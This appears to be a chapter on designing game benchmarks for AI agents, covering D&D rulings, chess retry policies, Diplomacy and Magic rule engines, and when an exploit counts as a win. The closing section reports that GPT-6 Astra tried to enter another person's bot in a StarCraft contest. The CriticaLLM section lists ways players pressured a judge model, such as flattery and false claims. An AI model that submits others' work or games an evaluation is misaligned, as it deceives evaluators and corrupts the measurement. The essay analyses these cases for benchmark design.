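A model can also act as game master. In *Setting the DC*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had models play the referee, the heroes and the monsters in Dungeons & Dragons combat. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each played 27 scenarios. The researchers scored the transcripts on six measures, including whether the model called the right functions, gave them the right details and kept track of the game state.

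The model acting as referee in this study had to call functions that checked matters such as whether a goblin could see its target. As Petrova (2026) explains in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, the program then calculated the result from the official rules. The model therefore decided which rule to use, but it could not simply announce that the goblin's arrow had hit. An incorrect function call is good evidence of a misunderstanding because the harness records it separately from whether the heroes won.

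Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most reliable of the three, with GPT-4o close behind. All of them made more mistakes as the games went on, such as attacking an enemy that was already dead or ignoring a condition that affected their own character. These are failures to keep track of the situation, and they can happen even when a model has learned the rules perfectly. According to Petrova, the automatic scores agreed closely with human reviewers' scores. The models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what an AI game master could do in December 2026.

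D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* tests current models using the engine of D20 Adventures, an open-source game based on the fifth edition of Dungeons & Dragons. Each model attempts 48 tests, each covering a single ruling, and five scripted adventures, all three times. A program does all the grading, so the scores don't depend on judgment by a model.

In D20 Bench's *Inspire and Thrust*, a bard named Ilya is in a warehouse fight beside an ally, Branka. The player writes that Ilya sings a quick verse to put heart into Branka, then thrusts a rapier at a thug. The model has one chance to rule on this. The correct answer has two parts:

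- an attack roll against the thug with the rapier;
- a bonus action, an extra action that some abilities use, for Bardic Inspiration on Branka.

The run fails if the model adds a different bonus action or sets a target number for a dice roll other than 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. The limit on target numbers is the game's own, since an ordinary game master may choose 12. The prompt is about 29,000 characters long and contains many such instructions, including one to prefer no roll unless there is real uncertainty, opposition or risk. House rules like these settle questions that Dungeons & Dragons leaves to the referee's judgement, which makes it fairer to mark an answer right or wrong.

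The rules don't settle everything. A bard can use Bardic Inspiration only a few times before resting, and the player never named it. Some referees would assume the player meant to use it, while others would treat the verse as decoration or ask first. A careful person at a table would ask, but the test allows only one reply and the answer key contains only one ruling. The test would therefore fail a model that declined to spend the player's limited ability, just as it would fail a model with no knowledge of that ability.

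By December 2026, the best models got nearly all the single rulings right. The counts below follow from D20 Bench's published percentages.

| Model | Rulings right, of 144 | Adventures finished cleanly, of 15 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 138 | 14 | 95 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 142 | 13 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 141 | 13 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 141 | 12 | 89 |
| Qwen4 Max | 141 | 11 | 86 |
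| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 136 | 11 | 84 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 137 | 9 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 112 | 11 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 123 | 8 | 69 |

Each of the nine overall scores equals the average of the two percentages, so the 15 adventure attempts count as much as the 144 rulings. Grok 4.7 came first although four models made more correct rulings, and it would have come third with one more failed adventure. The table is therefore better evidence that several models can apply these rules than that any one is the best game master.

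Researchers can ask players to assess rulings instead of checking them against an answer key. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game master built from older models, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. A separate judge model accepts or rejects each action before the game master responds, and must explain any rejection. All nine experienced players who tried the system had at least one action rejected. Six considered the rejections more or less legitimate and three did not.

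Players' opinions can cover cases with no single correct ruling, but they depend on what each player wanted to do. Berlaimont and colleagues concluded that their system could follow the rules of the game. However, six of the nine players in their survey found the checks fairly easy or easy to get around, which is a reason to doubt that conclusion. The researchers list 11 ways of putting pressure on the judge. A player who wants to open a chest from two squares away might beg, flatter the judge, or claim that other games commonly allow it.

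D20 Bench has 13 tests of whether a model can say no, for example to a character who uses equipment they don't own. Six models passed every run of these tests. But each test involves only one ruling, and a real player can keep arguing after the first refusal.

### What happens after an illegal move

When an agent proposes its own moves, the harness needs a policy for illegal ones. It can offer hints beforehand, allow retries, declare the game lost or substitute a move of its own.

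*LLM CHESS* combines the first three. The model can ask for a list of legal moves at any time. It gets three attempts to give a valid reply at each step and ten steps to make a move, and it loses the game if it runs out of either. In the December 2025 results, each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, and these forfeits mattered far more than checkmates.

| Outcome | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
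|---|---|---|
| Model wins by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model loses by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model forfeits | 24.4% | 71.9% |

A model could forfeit by using the wrong format or by requesting the board repeatedly until it ran out of its ten steps. The legal moves were always available on request, so a forfeit isn't proof that the model lacked knowledge of the rules of chess.

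Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, set a stricter test in its Game Arena, where AI models play one another. In the opening chess tournament in August 2025, models got no list of legal moves. A model that made an illegal move had three more tries and lost the game if all three failed. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (PedroPinhata, 2025) reported that all four matches on the first day ended 4–0, including o3's win over Kimi k2, which forfeited every game after failing to find a legal move. That result shows that o3 could follow the rules for longer than Kimi k2, but it shows almost nothing about how well o3 plays.

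Some tests are stricter about illegal moves. Records from December 2025 on the site chessbenchllm show Llama 3.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo forfeiting in the first few moves after two illegal attempts. In tournament chess between people, a second illegal move also normally loses the game.

Random replacement, the policy in *Alpha-Kitten*, keeps the game going, so a model doesn't forfeit a good position over one misplaced bracket. But the replacement can be a terrible move, and anyone reading the game will take it for the model's own. If LLM CHESS used random replacement, a model that never gave a legal reply would play like its random opponent and score about 50%, counting a draw as half a win. Under LLM CHESS's existing rules, no model without special training in reasoning beat that score.

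### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose each attempt at a move is illegal with probability e, the model gets r attempts at each move, and every attempt is independent of the others. The model fails at a move only if all r attempts are illegal, which has probability e^r. The chance of getting through n moves is then:

(1 − e^r)^n

A player whose moves are legal 99% of the time has e = 0.01. Over 60 moves with one attempt each, the chance of finishing without an illegal move is 0.99^60, or about 55%. With three attempts per move, the chance that all three are illegal is one in a million, so the player almost always finishes.

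| Legal attempts | One attempt per move | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 5% | 86% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 80% | under 0.001% | 9% | 62% |

Retries can therefore hide large differences in how often models break the rules. If one model breaks them on one attempt in ten and another on one in a hundred, then with a single attempt per move the first would hardly ever finish a game, while the second would finish more than half of its games. With three attempts per move, both would finish nearly all of them. With four, as in Game Arena, even a model that breaks the rules on a fifth of its attempts would finish 91% of its games.

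But real errors are not independent. In chess, a bishop that stands between its own king and an enemy rook can't move at all, because any move would expose the king. A model that has overlooked the rook may try three bishop moves in a row, all illegal for the same reason. *LLM CHESS* ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, which can make this worse because low randomness makes a model more likely to repeat its previous answer.

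Suppose half of the 99% player's errors are slips, which a retry nearly always fixes, and half are misunderstandings, which a retry never fixes. Misunderstandings then affect 0.5% of moves, so the chance of finishing 60 moves with three attempts at each is about 0.995^60, or 74%. If all the errors were misunderstandings, retries would not help and the chance would stay at 55%.

Errors can also cluster in particular games. A model might play nine games out of ten without an illegal move but lose track of the board in the tenth, where 10% of its moves are illegal. Overall, 99% of its moves would still be legal, yet it would finish about 90% of its games even with no retries. So a designer can't calculate how many games a model will finish from its average rate of legal moves, or the other way round.

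Error messages make a second attempt easier than the first. If the harness returns the reason a move was illegal, the model is partly learning the rules from the engine, and even a bare "illegal" lets it rule out one option. This may be reasonable in a test of strategy, but a test of rule understanding should count first attempts separately. *LLM CHESS* records how often a model tries an invalid move, as well as how its games end.

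### What the board leaves out

*LLM CHESS* gives the model each turn as a separate problem, with no record of earlier moves. The paper's reason is that a machine should be able to find the best move from the board alone. This is nearly true of chess, but some of its rules depend on earlier moves.

Castling moves the king and a rook together, and a player may do it only if neither piece has moved before. Suppose Black's king and rook are on their starting squares with nothing between them, but a white bishop attacks a square the king would have to cross, so Black cannot castle this turn. If neither piece has moved, Black can block the bishop and castle next turn. If the king moved earlier and came back, Black cannot castle even after blocking the bishop. The board and the list of legal moves are the same in both cases, so a player cannot tell from them whether blocking the bishop would make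 castling legal.

The list shows whether the model can castle now and whether it can capture en passant, a special pawn capture available only immediately after the opponent's pawn advances two squares. It doesn't show whether the opponent will be able to castle.

Repetition is a bigger problem. In *LLM CHESS*, a game is a draw if the same position occurs five times, or if 75 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. A winning model can't tell from the board that its next move will cause the fifth repetition. It is also unusually likely to make that move, because a player with no memory tends to give the same answer to the same position. A random opponent will usually break the cycle by accident, but a losing chess engine benefits from continuing it, since a draw is better than a loss.

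The researchers tested several changes to the information and tools available, running 30 games against the random opponent in each condition with two models at low reasoning effort. A draw again counts as half a win in the scores.

| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Previous moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
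| No access to legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, no tools except for moving | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| As in the row above, with previous moves added | 66.7% | 95.0% |

Adding the previous moves helped both models in the standard version, but slightly lowered both scores when the board and the legal moves were already in the prompt. There were too few games to show clearly whether the history helps. The interface had a larger effect on o4-mini, which gained more than 23 points when it no longer had to ask for information. Grok 3 Mini evidently relied on the list of legal moves, but o4-mini also scored higher with no access to it, possibly by chance or because it had one less tool to misuse.

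The experiment doesn't show that the history is unimportant in general, since a random opponent seldom takes advantage of a player who doesn't know it. A designer can supply most of the missing facts with little extra text. FEN, a standard one-line description of a chess position, includes both players' castling rights, any possible en passant capture and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. It doesn't include repetitions, so the harness would have to add a count of them.

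Leaving out a record of the turn would matter more in Magic. Some cards copy themselves once for every spell that players have already cast that turn, so the best play can differ even when the table looks the same. XMage counts these spells, but an agent without that record would have to guess how many copies its card would make.

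## How designers find and settle edge cases

Designers can find many of a complicated game's edge cases before the agents do and decide what should happen in each, but they can't remove them all. Rare cases matter because games are long. If the rules don't settle one decision in 500 and a game contains 300 decisions, about 45% of games will include at least one such decision.

### Choosing an edition and cutting the game down

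Designers first choose one edition of the rules and a cut-off date for its corrections. Editions of *Diplomacy*, for example, differ on what happens when a player forgets an order. A player who loses provinces called supply centres may have to remove units. If the player doesn't name a unit, the adjudicator removes the farthest one. Older rules measured the distance from the player's home centres. The 2023 rules measure it from any centre the player owns, as Kruijswijk notes in *Version 3.0 of DATC published* (2024). A French army in captured Moscow is therefore among the first units removed under the older rules and among the last under the new ones. An AI agent that sends an unreadable order can trigger this rule, so the choice of edition can affect its score.

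After that change, the developer of webDiplomacy, a site for playing the game online, updated the site's program to measure distance in moves between territories and to break ties alphabetically. A program needs a rule for ties, even an arbitrary one, because it can't leave them for the players to settle.

Settling on one version of the rules is harder for *Magic* because they change with every new set. A benchmark that follows each update will change several times a year, while one that keeps the wording of a fixed date will have comparable scores over time but differ more and more from the game that newer models have read about. Giving the agent the chosen text reduces this problem, though the agent may still rely on what it remembers.

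A designer can also cut parts of the game. DungeonBench, for example, leaves out spells that depend on a referee's judgement. In 2024, Kruijswijk similarly removed a large section on Colonial Diplomacy, a variant with special rules for the Suez Canal and the Trans-Siberian railway. Few people play the variant, and he doubted that documentation of variants could ever be complete.

Adding a rule can reopen cases that an earlier ruling had settled. Some Diplomacy variants let units in coastal provinces carry armies, so two convoyed armies can attack each other's carriers directly. Kruijswijk points out that the 1982 rule on convoy paradoxes can't resolve this, because it protects a supporting unit and neither army attacks one. The Szykman rule still works, since it applies to the convoys themselves.

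### Writing down every departure

Once the scope is fixed, the designer can go through the printed rules and record where the program differs. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Rule Exceptions and Interpretations* is an early example, written in 1990 for a program that adjudicated games by email and numbered to match the printed rulebook. Players had to write out the full route of every convoy, such as London–English Channel–Belgium, so the printed rule on ambiguous routes never applied. The list also describes a position where following another printed rule literally has unintended results, and explains what the program does instead.

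A solution that suits one way of playing may not suit another. Software can insist on a full route, but Kruijswijk argues that a referee at a table should accept an order without one if only one route is possible, because the meaning is clear even though the order is badly written. A harness that lets a model write its orders in ordinary English also has to handle orders that are badly written but clear.

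Programmers can also leave a disputed ruling to whoever sets up the game. The Diplomatic Pouch's *The DPjudge Adjudication Algorithm* describes a program with an option that decides what happens when an army tries to travel by a fleet that doesn't exist. One setting changes the army's order to a hold, while the other leaves the army without a convoy. The choice can change a battle, because only a unit that holds can receive support to stay where it is. Two benchmarks that used this program could therefore produce different results from the same orders, and naming the program would not explain the difference.

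Mage-bench puts its workarounds in the layer that connects the XMage engine to the models, rather than in XMage itself. Someone investigating a strange result can then test whether it also happens in XMage alone.

Writing down an open case also means ruling on it. Kruijswijk ranks the considerations as follows:

1. Nobody should be able to use the ruling to gain an unfair advantage.
2. The ruling should be unambiguous.
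3. It should respect the game's history.
4. It should work both face to face and online.
5. It should be no more complex than necessary.
6. It should not surprise someone who knows only the basic rules.

This order makes sense for a hobby with decades of settled habits. In a test of strategy, avoiding surprise should rank higher, because an unexpected ruling can lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to its planning. Kruijswijk also warns against ambitious repairs. He thinks the publisher Hasbro made some ordinary situations in the board game *Acquire* worse when it fixed some theoretical ones.

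### Games that may never end

Nearly every benchmark also needs a limit on how long a game can last. Chess, Go and Magic each have different rules against endless play.

In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Modern tournament rules end the game automatically at the fifth occurrence or after 75 such moves, and *LLM CHESS* uses these limits. Two knights can force checkmate against a king and pawn in some positions, but a few of those wins need more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so the defender can claim a draw under the 50-move rule. The international chess federation once allowed extra moves for certain endings, then went back to 50 for all of them.

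Go's basic repetition rule stops a player from immediately recreating the previous position, but it allows longer cycles. Many rule sets therefore ban any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. The number of possible positions is finite, so a game under this rule must eventually end. Japanese rules allow the longer cycles, and the game then ends without a result if both players agree. Whether a repeating move is legal can therefore depend on which rule set a benchmark uses.

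Magic's rules treat a loop differently depending on whether a player can stop it. If a sequence of forced actions would repeat forever, the game is a draw. If a player can repeat a sequence at will, they name a number of repetitions and play continues from the result. If the choices of several players keep a loop going, the rules generally require the player whose turn it is to choose something else.

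A rules engine can't apply Magic's draw rule perfectly. Checking for repeated positions, as in chess, misses a loop that gives a player 1 extra life each time, because the position is never the same twice. Churchill and colleagues proved that no program can determine, for every possible Magic game, whether it will end, so the engine needs some limit on the number of steps. If a loop is optional, a person can say "a million times", but an agent whose harness has no such shortcut has to repeat the steps one by one until it runs out of tool calls.

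A cap on turns or time keeps a game from running indefinitely, but the designer then has to decide who wins an unfinished game. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) has language models write bots that play *StarCraft: Brood War* against one another. A game normally ends when one side has lost all its buildings. If that hasn't happened after 86,400 frames of game time, or 60 minutes, the bot with the higher score for destroying enemy units and buildings wins.

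Suppose that after 60 minutes, bot A has 42,000 points for destruction but only two buildings and almost no army. Bot B has 35,000 points, twenty buildings and a large army that will reach A's last building a minute later. These figures are invented, but the winner depends entirely on the cap and the tie-break:

| Rule for ending the game | Result |
|---|---|
| No cap | B wins |
| 60-minute cap, higher destruction score wins | A wins |
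| 60-minute cap, more surviving buildings wins | B wins |
| 60-minute cap, unfinished games are draws | Draw |
| 65-minute cap, higher destruction score wins | B wins before the cap |

The destruction score is still a reasonable tie-break. If every unfinished game were a draw, a losing bot could escape defeat by hiding one building in a corner. Counting surviving buildings would reward a bot that built dozens of them and never fought. But any tie-break gives the agent something to aim for besides winning, so the designer should tell the agent which tie-break applies. The designer should also publish what share of games reached the cap, because the tie-break hardly matters at 1% but is a large part of what the benchmark measures at 30%.

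### The Diplomacy test cases

After settling the rules on paper, the designer has to check that the program follows them. The Diplomacy Adjudicator Test Cases (DATC) are the best-known example of how to do this for a board game. Kruijswijk wrote them when several Diplomacy programs were in use. Many had bugs, and players couldn't tell which ones to trust, so they were reluctant to try new ones. Writing the test cases took longer than the few evenings he had expected.

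Each case gives a set of orders and the correct result. The cases are grouped by subject, with separate groups for support, convoys, retreats and so on. Case 6.D.21 tests whether a unit can cut an enemy's support while losing its own province:

| Order | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Austria: fleet in Trieste holds | Stays in Trieste |
| Italy: army in Venice attacks Trieste | Fails |
| Italy: army in Tyrolia supports that attack | Germany cuts the support |
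| Germany: army in Munich attacks Tyrolia | Fails, and Russia dislodges the army |
| Russia: army in Silesia attacks Munich | Succeeds |
| Russia: army in Berlin supports that attack | Support stands |

Germany's attack on Tyrolia is too weak to succeed, but it cuts the Italian support there. Italy then attacks Trieste with a strength of 1 against 1 and fails. A programmer might remove the German army first, because Russia has dislodged it, and only then check which supports are still valid. That program would find nothing attacking Tyrolia, give Italy a strength of 2, and wrongly remove the Austrian fleet. The position uses only basic rules and has one correct answer, so a program that gets it wrong has a bug.

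Fixing an adjudicator's bug in one position may not fix it in a similar one. In *DATC and DATC Test Case 6.E.15*, an archived newsgroup thread, a participant quotes Kruijswijk on three cases that exposed bugs in an existing adjudicator, the DPTG. Players had long known about one of the bugs. Even with that bug fixed, the program would still have failed when the same situation was part of a circular movement, in which units move round in a ring. The third bug was unrelated.

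Other cases have no answer that everyone accepts. For these, the suite describes the ambiguity and recommends a ruling. It also includes information on the official rulebooks back to 1971 and comments by the game's designer, so programmers can see the alternatives.

In Diplomacy, Spain has two coasts, and an order to move a fleet there must name one. In Kruijswijk's test case 6.B.7, a French fleet attacks the north coast and an Italian fleet attacks the south coast, each with one support, but the French support order names only "Spain". If that order counts, the attacks tie and neither fleet enters; otherwise Italy wins by 2 to 1. Kruijswijk prefers to count it, but adds that a website that checks orders as players enter them shouldn't offer a support order without a coast. A benchmark that gives agents a list of legal moves can also avoid the question by leaving such orders off the list.

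Programmers don't have to accept every recommendation. One open-source adjudicator keeps several disputed cases in its automatic tests but marks them as expected failures, with comments explaining why. Keeping the cases is more useful than deleting them, because users can see which rulings differ. Kruijswijk reports small differences of this kind among programs that otherwise follow the suite.

### Testing new cards in a Magic engine

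Nobody could write an equivalent suite for every combination of Magic cards, so developers test cards as they add them. XMage's *Development Testing Tools*, last edited in April 2023, describes a test mode in which a developer can place any card anywhere. A few lines set up the earlier example of Lightning Bolt and Grizzly Bears:

```
battlefield:Human:Mountain:1
hand:Human:Lightning Bolt:1
battlefield:Computer:Grizzly Bears:1
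```

The developer can now cast the spell and see whether the Bears die, without playing through a game to reach that position. XMage also recommends opening the program twice and playing both sides, which gives full control over attacks, blocks and responses.

Developers write automatic tests for checks they want to repeat. *Testing Cards*, from another open-source Magic engine, gives an example test that creates two players, puts Lightning Bolt in a hand and checks that it deals 3 damage. That engine's tools can also compare the whole game state before and after an effect, which should catch unintended changes as well as missing ones.

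Tests need to check that a card works and that players can't use it in ways the rules forbid. In *More comprehensive tests* (2015), a developer called BetaSteward asked XMage's other contributors to cover these negative scenarios too. For Lightning Bolt, a negative test might check that a player can't cast it without red mana, or can't aim it at a creature that spells can't target.

Players report the bugs that these tests miss. XMage takes support requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and runs a beta server where people can try unreleased features. Under its testing guide, developers should write a new test for any error the existing tests don't cover. The test should fail at first and pass once the bug is fixed. It then stays in the collection, so developers find out at once if a later change brings the bug back.

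These tests mostly check cards individually or in combinations that somebody thought of, so they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. If the same developer writes the card's code and its test, a misreading of the card can end up in both, and the test will pass anyway. Developers can avoid this by taking the expected result from the publisher's official ruling, where one exists.

### Comparing programs and letting people play

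A designer can look for misreadings of the rules by giving the same position and moves to two independent programs. If the results differ, at least one program has a bug or the rule has two readings. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly if one program borrowed from the other. For example, mage-go's developers consulted XMage's cards to check the rules, so the two engines may agree on a card because both contain XMage's error.

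Designers can also check a program against records of real games. *godip*, an open-source Diplomacy adjudicator, passes the DATC, and its developers also tested it against more than 5,000 games played by people. Real games are full of ordinary mistakes and odd orders that a test writer might never think of, but they hardly ever contain the rare loops that make up much of the DATC's section on convoys.

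People can also find problems that no comparison of programs would reveal, because players use rules in ways that designers don't expect. In case 6.G.8 of DATC version 3.0, a French army in Belgium is ordered to move to neighbouring Holland "via convoy", but no fleet is ordered to carry it. The English army in Holland is leaving, so the French army could move there by land. Under Kruijswijk's new ruling, it stays in Belgium.

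A player called JECE objected in the discussion of that version. JECE almost always wrote "via convoy" on such moves, taking it to mean that the army should get there by any available route, including by land. Kruijswijk, who had called the change irrelevant to actual play, replied that he had never heard this argument in more than two decades of work on the suite. He kept his ruling, partly because Thomas Haver, who worked on the new rulebook, had said that the army should not fall back on the land route. But he admitted he had doubts, and said he would prefer either to drop "via convoy" from the rules or to make it compulsory for every convoy.

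A benchmark benefits from having at least two groups of people play the game. Experts will notice where the program departs from the game they know, but they can miss gaps in the supplied instructions because they fill them in from memory. Newcomers who have only those instructions will reveal the gaps. Even careful experts make mistakes, as Peper and colleagues found when other players checked the answers to their questions about board games.

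### When the program and the rulebook disagree

By this stage, the designer usually has a list of cases in which the program departs from the printed rules, and has to decide whether the program or the rules should count.

The main argument for giving the program priority over the rulebook is consistency. The program treats every agent the same way and gives an immediate result. If the rulebook had priority, somebody would have to check every game for cases where the program was wrong and work out what should have happened instead. That is often impossible, because one different result early in a game can change every later decision. People also learn many computer games by seeing what the program does, and it is reasonable to expect an agent to do the same.

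The argument for following the rulebook when it conflicts with the program is that the rulebook defines the game named in the results. If a test is meant to measure how well an agent reads rules, a program that penalizes the agent for reading a rule correctly and acting on it is faulty. Always following the program would turn every bug into a rule, including bugs that nobody has found yet, and would weaken comparisons with people who learned the printed game.

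The choice could put models that already know the game at a disadvantage. Suppose a model has read years of Diplomacy discussions and learned JECE's habit of writing "via convoy" to be safe. Kruijswijk thought that webDiplomacy probably still allowed this, but warned JECE not to expect the same from other sites. On a site that follows the new ruling, the habit can leave an army stranded, so the model could score lower than one that had read only the site's own instructions and never learned the habit.

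Telling the agent where the program's rules differ from the printed ones helps, but may not be enough. A model that knows the printed version of a game may ignore a short note about an exception. The Gemini models that Świechowski and colleagues tested did something similar when they assumed rules that their game's description left out. Designers could measure this by setting up a few positions where the printed rule and the program's rule lead to different best moves, and scoring those positions separately.

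The designer should let the program's behavior stand in games already under way and use the rulebook to decide what to change between versions of the test. If the printed rule is clear and the program breaks it, the designer should fix the program and rerun the games that the bug could have affected. If the printed rule is ambiguous, the designer can keep the program's interpretation, as long as the agent can look it up. Deliberate changes to the rules, such as simplifications in a digital edition, can stay on the same condition, as they do in Epoch AI's test on Earthborne Rangers.

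Human baseline players should get the same list of differences as the agent. Otherwise, the test would compare an agent that has read the exceptions with people who have to discover them while playing.

### What outside reviewers found in 2026

Designers tend to overlook their own assumptions, so an outside review is a useful last check before publication. In October 2026, Epoch AI began grading AI benchmarks, including ones by other organisations, to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, it reported on eight more benchmarks. It graded one as Verified and three as Flawed, and did not have enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are in general.

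Reviewers have examined coding benchmarks more closely than games. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) reports that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks checked by human reviewers, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another popular set, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. OpenAI had reviewed the tasks using AI agents under human supervision and a separate group of human reviewers. It did not create SWE-Bench Pro, but it has a stake in the findings because its models compete on the benchmark.

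Coding tasks and games can both be faulty because they enforce requirements that aren't written down. For example, a programming task's hidden tests may check for a particular error message that the instructions don't mention, so a program that meets every written requirement can still fail. Similarly, an agent can lose a game because of a rule that isn't in the rulebook.

Flaws like these can also put a weaker model ahead of a better one, as Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns. Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject correct answers unless they meet an unstated requirement. One model solves 90% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones, so it scores 63%. Another solves only 80% of the sound tasks but scores 63.5%, because it also guesses the unstated requirement in a quarter of the broken ones, perhaps after seeing similar tasks in training.

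Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. All of this would work for games. The hidden requirements would be the designer's list of rulings, and the second score could leave out games in which a disputed rule affected the result. If a model's rank changes between the two scores, readers know that its position depends on how the designer settled those cases.

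### Publishing a version with each change

Each correction changes the test slightly. JECE also asked that players be able to find out whether a program follows the old or the new reading of the DATC. The developer of webDiplomacy published the new edition at an address that includes its version number, and promised that the file there would not change unless Kruijswijk asked. A programmer can then claim to follow version 3.0, and anyone can look up what that version says.

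A game benchmark needs more than one such number, because its scores can change with the edition of the rules, the rules engine, the harness and any options the designer has set. Few benchmarks publish all this. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests, including the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks that ask fixed questions.

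None of the eight papers gave the cost of running the models in any form. None fully identified the exact packaged copy of the evaluation software, which another researcher would need to repeat the evaluation. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and only once, so the averages are approximate. They also measure how openly a paper reports its test, not how good the test is, since a paper can describe a faulty test in full detail.

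When a correction affects few games, a designer can replay those games under the new rules and publish both results, as Shadarevian and colleagues did after correcting their rulebooks. If a correction changes the task itself, the old and new scores shouldn't appear in the same table. McPheeters labels the first StarCraft results v0.1 and gives each model one hour to write its bot, but plans later versions with much more time. A model may score higher in those versions only because it had more time.

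## When an exploit counts as winning

Sometimes a designer has to change a test because an agent has found an unexpected way to win. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra used a single card to get perfect scores in *Earthborne Rangers*, and in a *StarCraft* programming contest it tried to enter a bot that somebody else had written. Both were exploits, because the software allowed them and the designers had not meant to measure them. Only the first was a fair win, but a simple argument would accept both:

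1. The rules of a game determine what counts as winning it.
2. In a computer game, the program fixes the rules.
3. Therefore, any win that the program allows is a real win.

### Where the argument breaks down

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the first premise strong support in 1978, when he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could get the ball into the hole more easily by carrying it there, but golf exists only because its rules forbid this. On Suits's account, a cheat can't win because someone who breaks the rules has stopped playing the game.

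But a contest has rules beyond those of the game. The international chess federation's laws have one part on how the pieces move and another on competitions, which forbids players to take advice during a game. A player who secretly gets moves from a computer breaks the tournament's rules even though every move is legal in chess.

The second premise, that the program determines the rules, is weaker. Suppose an update to XMage made Lightning Bolt deal 4 damage instead of 3. *Magic* players would call this a bug because they judge the program by the text on the card. If the program determined the rules, 4 would be the correct damage. The premise is more plausible for *NetHack*, whose source code is the only complete statement of its mechanics. But *NetHack*'s developers fix bugs too, so even they compare the program with some idea of how the game should work.

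A better version of the premise is that the program decides who won a match, as a referee does, but not what the rules are. In the 1986 football World Cup, Diego Maradona punched the ball into England's net. The referee missed the handball, the goal stood, and Argentina won 2–1. That is still the official result, even though handling the ball is still against the rules.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would only be about the game. People read a benchmark score as evidence about the agent, which also assumes that winning required the ability the test is supposed to measure. If it didn't, a fair win can be poor evidence of that ability.

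Exploits therefore need different treatment depending on what the agent did:

| What the agent did | The program | The written rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a strong strategy | Allows it | Allow it | A pair of cards that wins quickly |
| Used a bug | Allows it | Forbid it, or clearly intend something else | An engine lets a player spend the same mana twice |
| Acted outside the game | Usually can't detect it | Leave it to the rules of the contest | A chess player gets moves from a computer |

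Whether an exploit counts as winning depends on which rules are in force. The pass attack on KataGo, for example, wins under one way of scoring Go but loses under the others.

### One card in Earthborne Rangers

In Earthborne Rangers, fatigue shortens the day by using up the player's deck, so Epoch AI considers keeping it low the key to success. As an invented example, suppose a player starts the day with 30 cards, and each round draws one and loses two more to fatigue. The day lasts 10 rounds, but without fatigue it would last 30, so a player could gain a lot from a card that avoids fatigue.

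The base game contains a card that does roughly this. Epoch AI does not name it, but says it bypasses many of the strategic and tactical parts of the game that the benchmark is meant to measure, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. A player who can ignore both has far more time for objectives. Earlier models had used the card, but Astra was the first to realise its full potential. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to an October 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's page about Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers.

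Astra followed the rules and didn't exploit a bug. Epoch AI called its method "a legitimate approach", and the best player in the human baseline had used the same card. But the researchers wanted to measure how well a model learns the whole game, not whether it can find "one weird trick", so they banned the card on September 22, 2026. They removed it from play and from all the reference material, so an agent under the new rules can't find out that it exists.

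To check whether the ban made older scores misleading, the researchers also had several other leading models play without the card. Their main scores did not change significantly. The researchers replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from the new version, and Astra's published score also comes from a run without the card. They left the scores of all other older models unchanged, and acknowledged that the ban was "unfortunately a retroactive change".

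The result is plausible, because a model that never gained much from the card should lose little without it. But finding no significant change does not prove that there was none. Epoch AI now runs each model about five times, and with so few runs a real difference of one objective could look like chance.

The ban creates a bigger problem for the comparison with people. The human players took part between July 15 and August 15, before the ban, and the best of them had the card. The top human score on the benchmark's charts therefore comes from a game with the card, while the newest models play without it. Epoch's researchers report a check on models but not on people. The ban may make the newest models look weaker against the best human than they would under the same rules.

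### Changing a game after a model has beaten it

The best argument for the ban is that the card had made the score uninformative. If one discovery is enough for a perfect score, the benchmark can't distinguish a model that understands the whole game from one that understands a single card. Scores would also soon saturate as other models learned to do the same.

Contamination makes this worse. A model would struggle to fully understand Earthborne Rangers from a few web pages, but the advice to take a particular card fits in one sentence. A later model trained on that sentence could get a perfect score without learning anything during the test. Banning the card prevents this, while leaving it unnamed only delays it.

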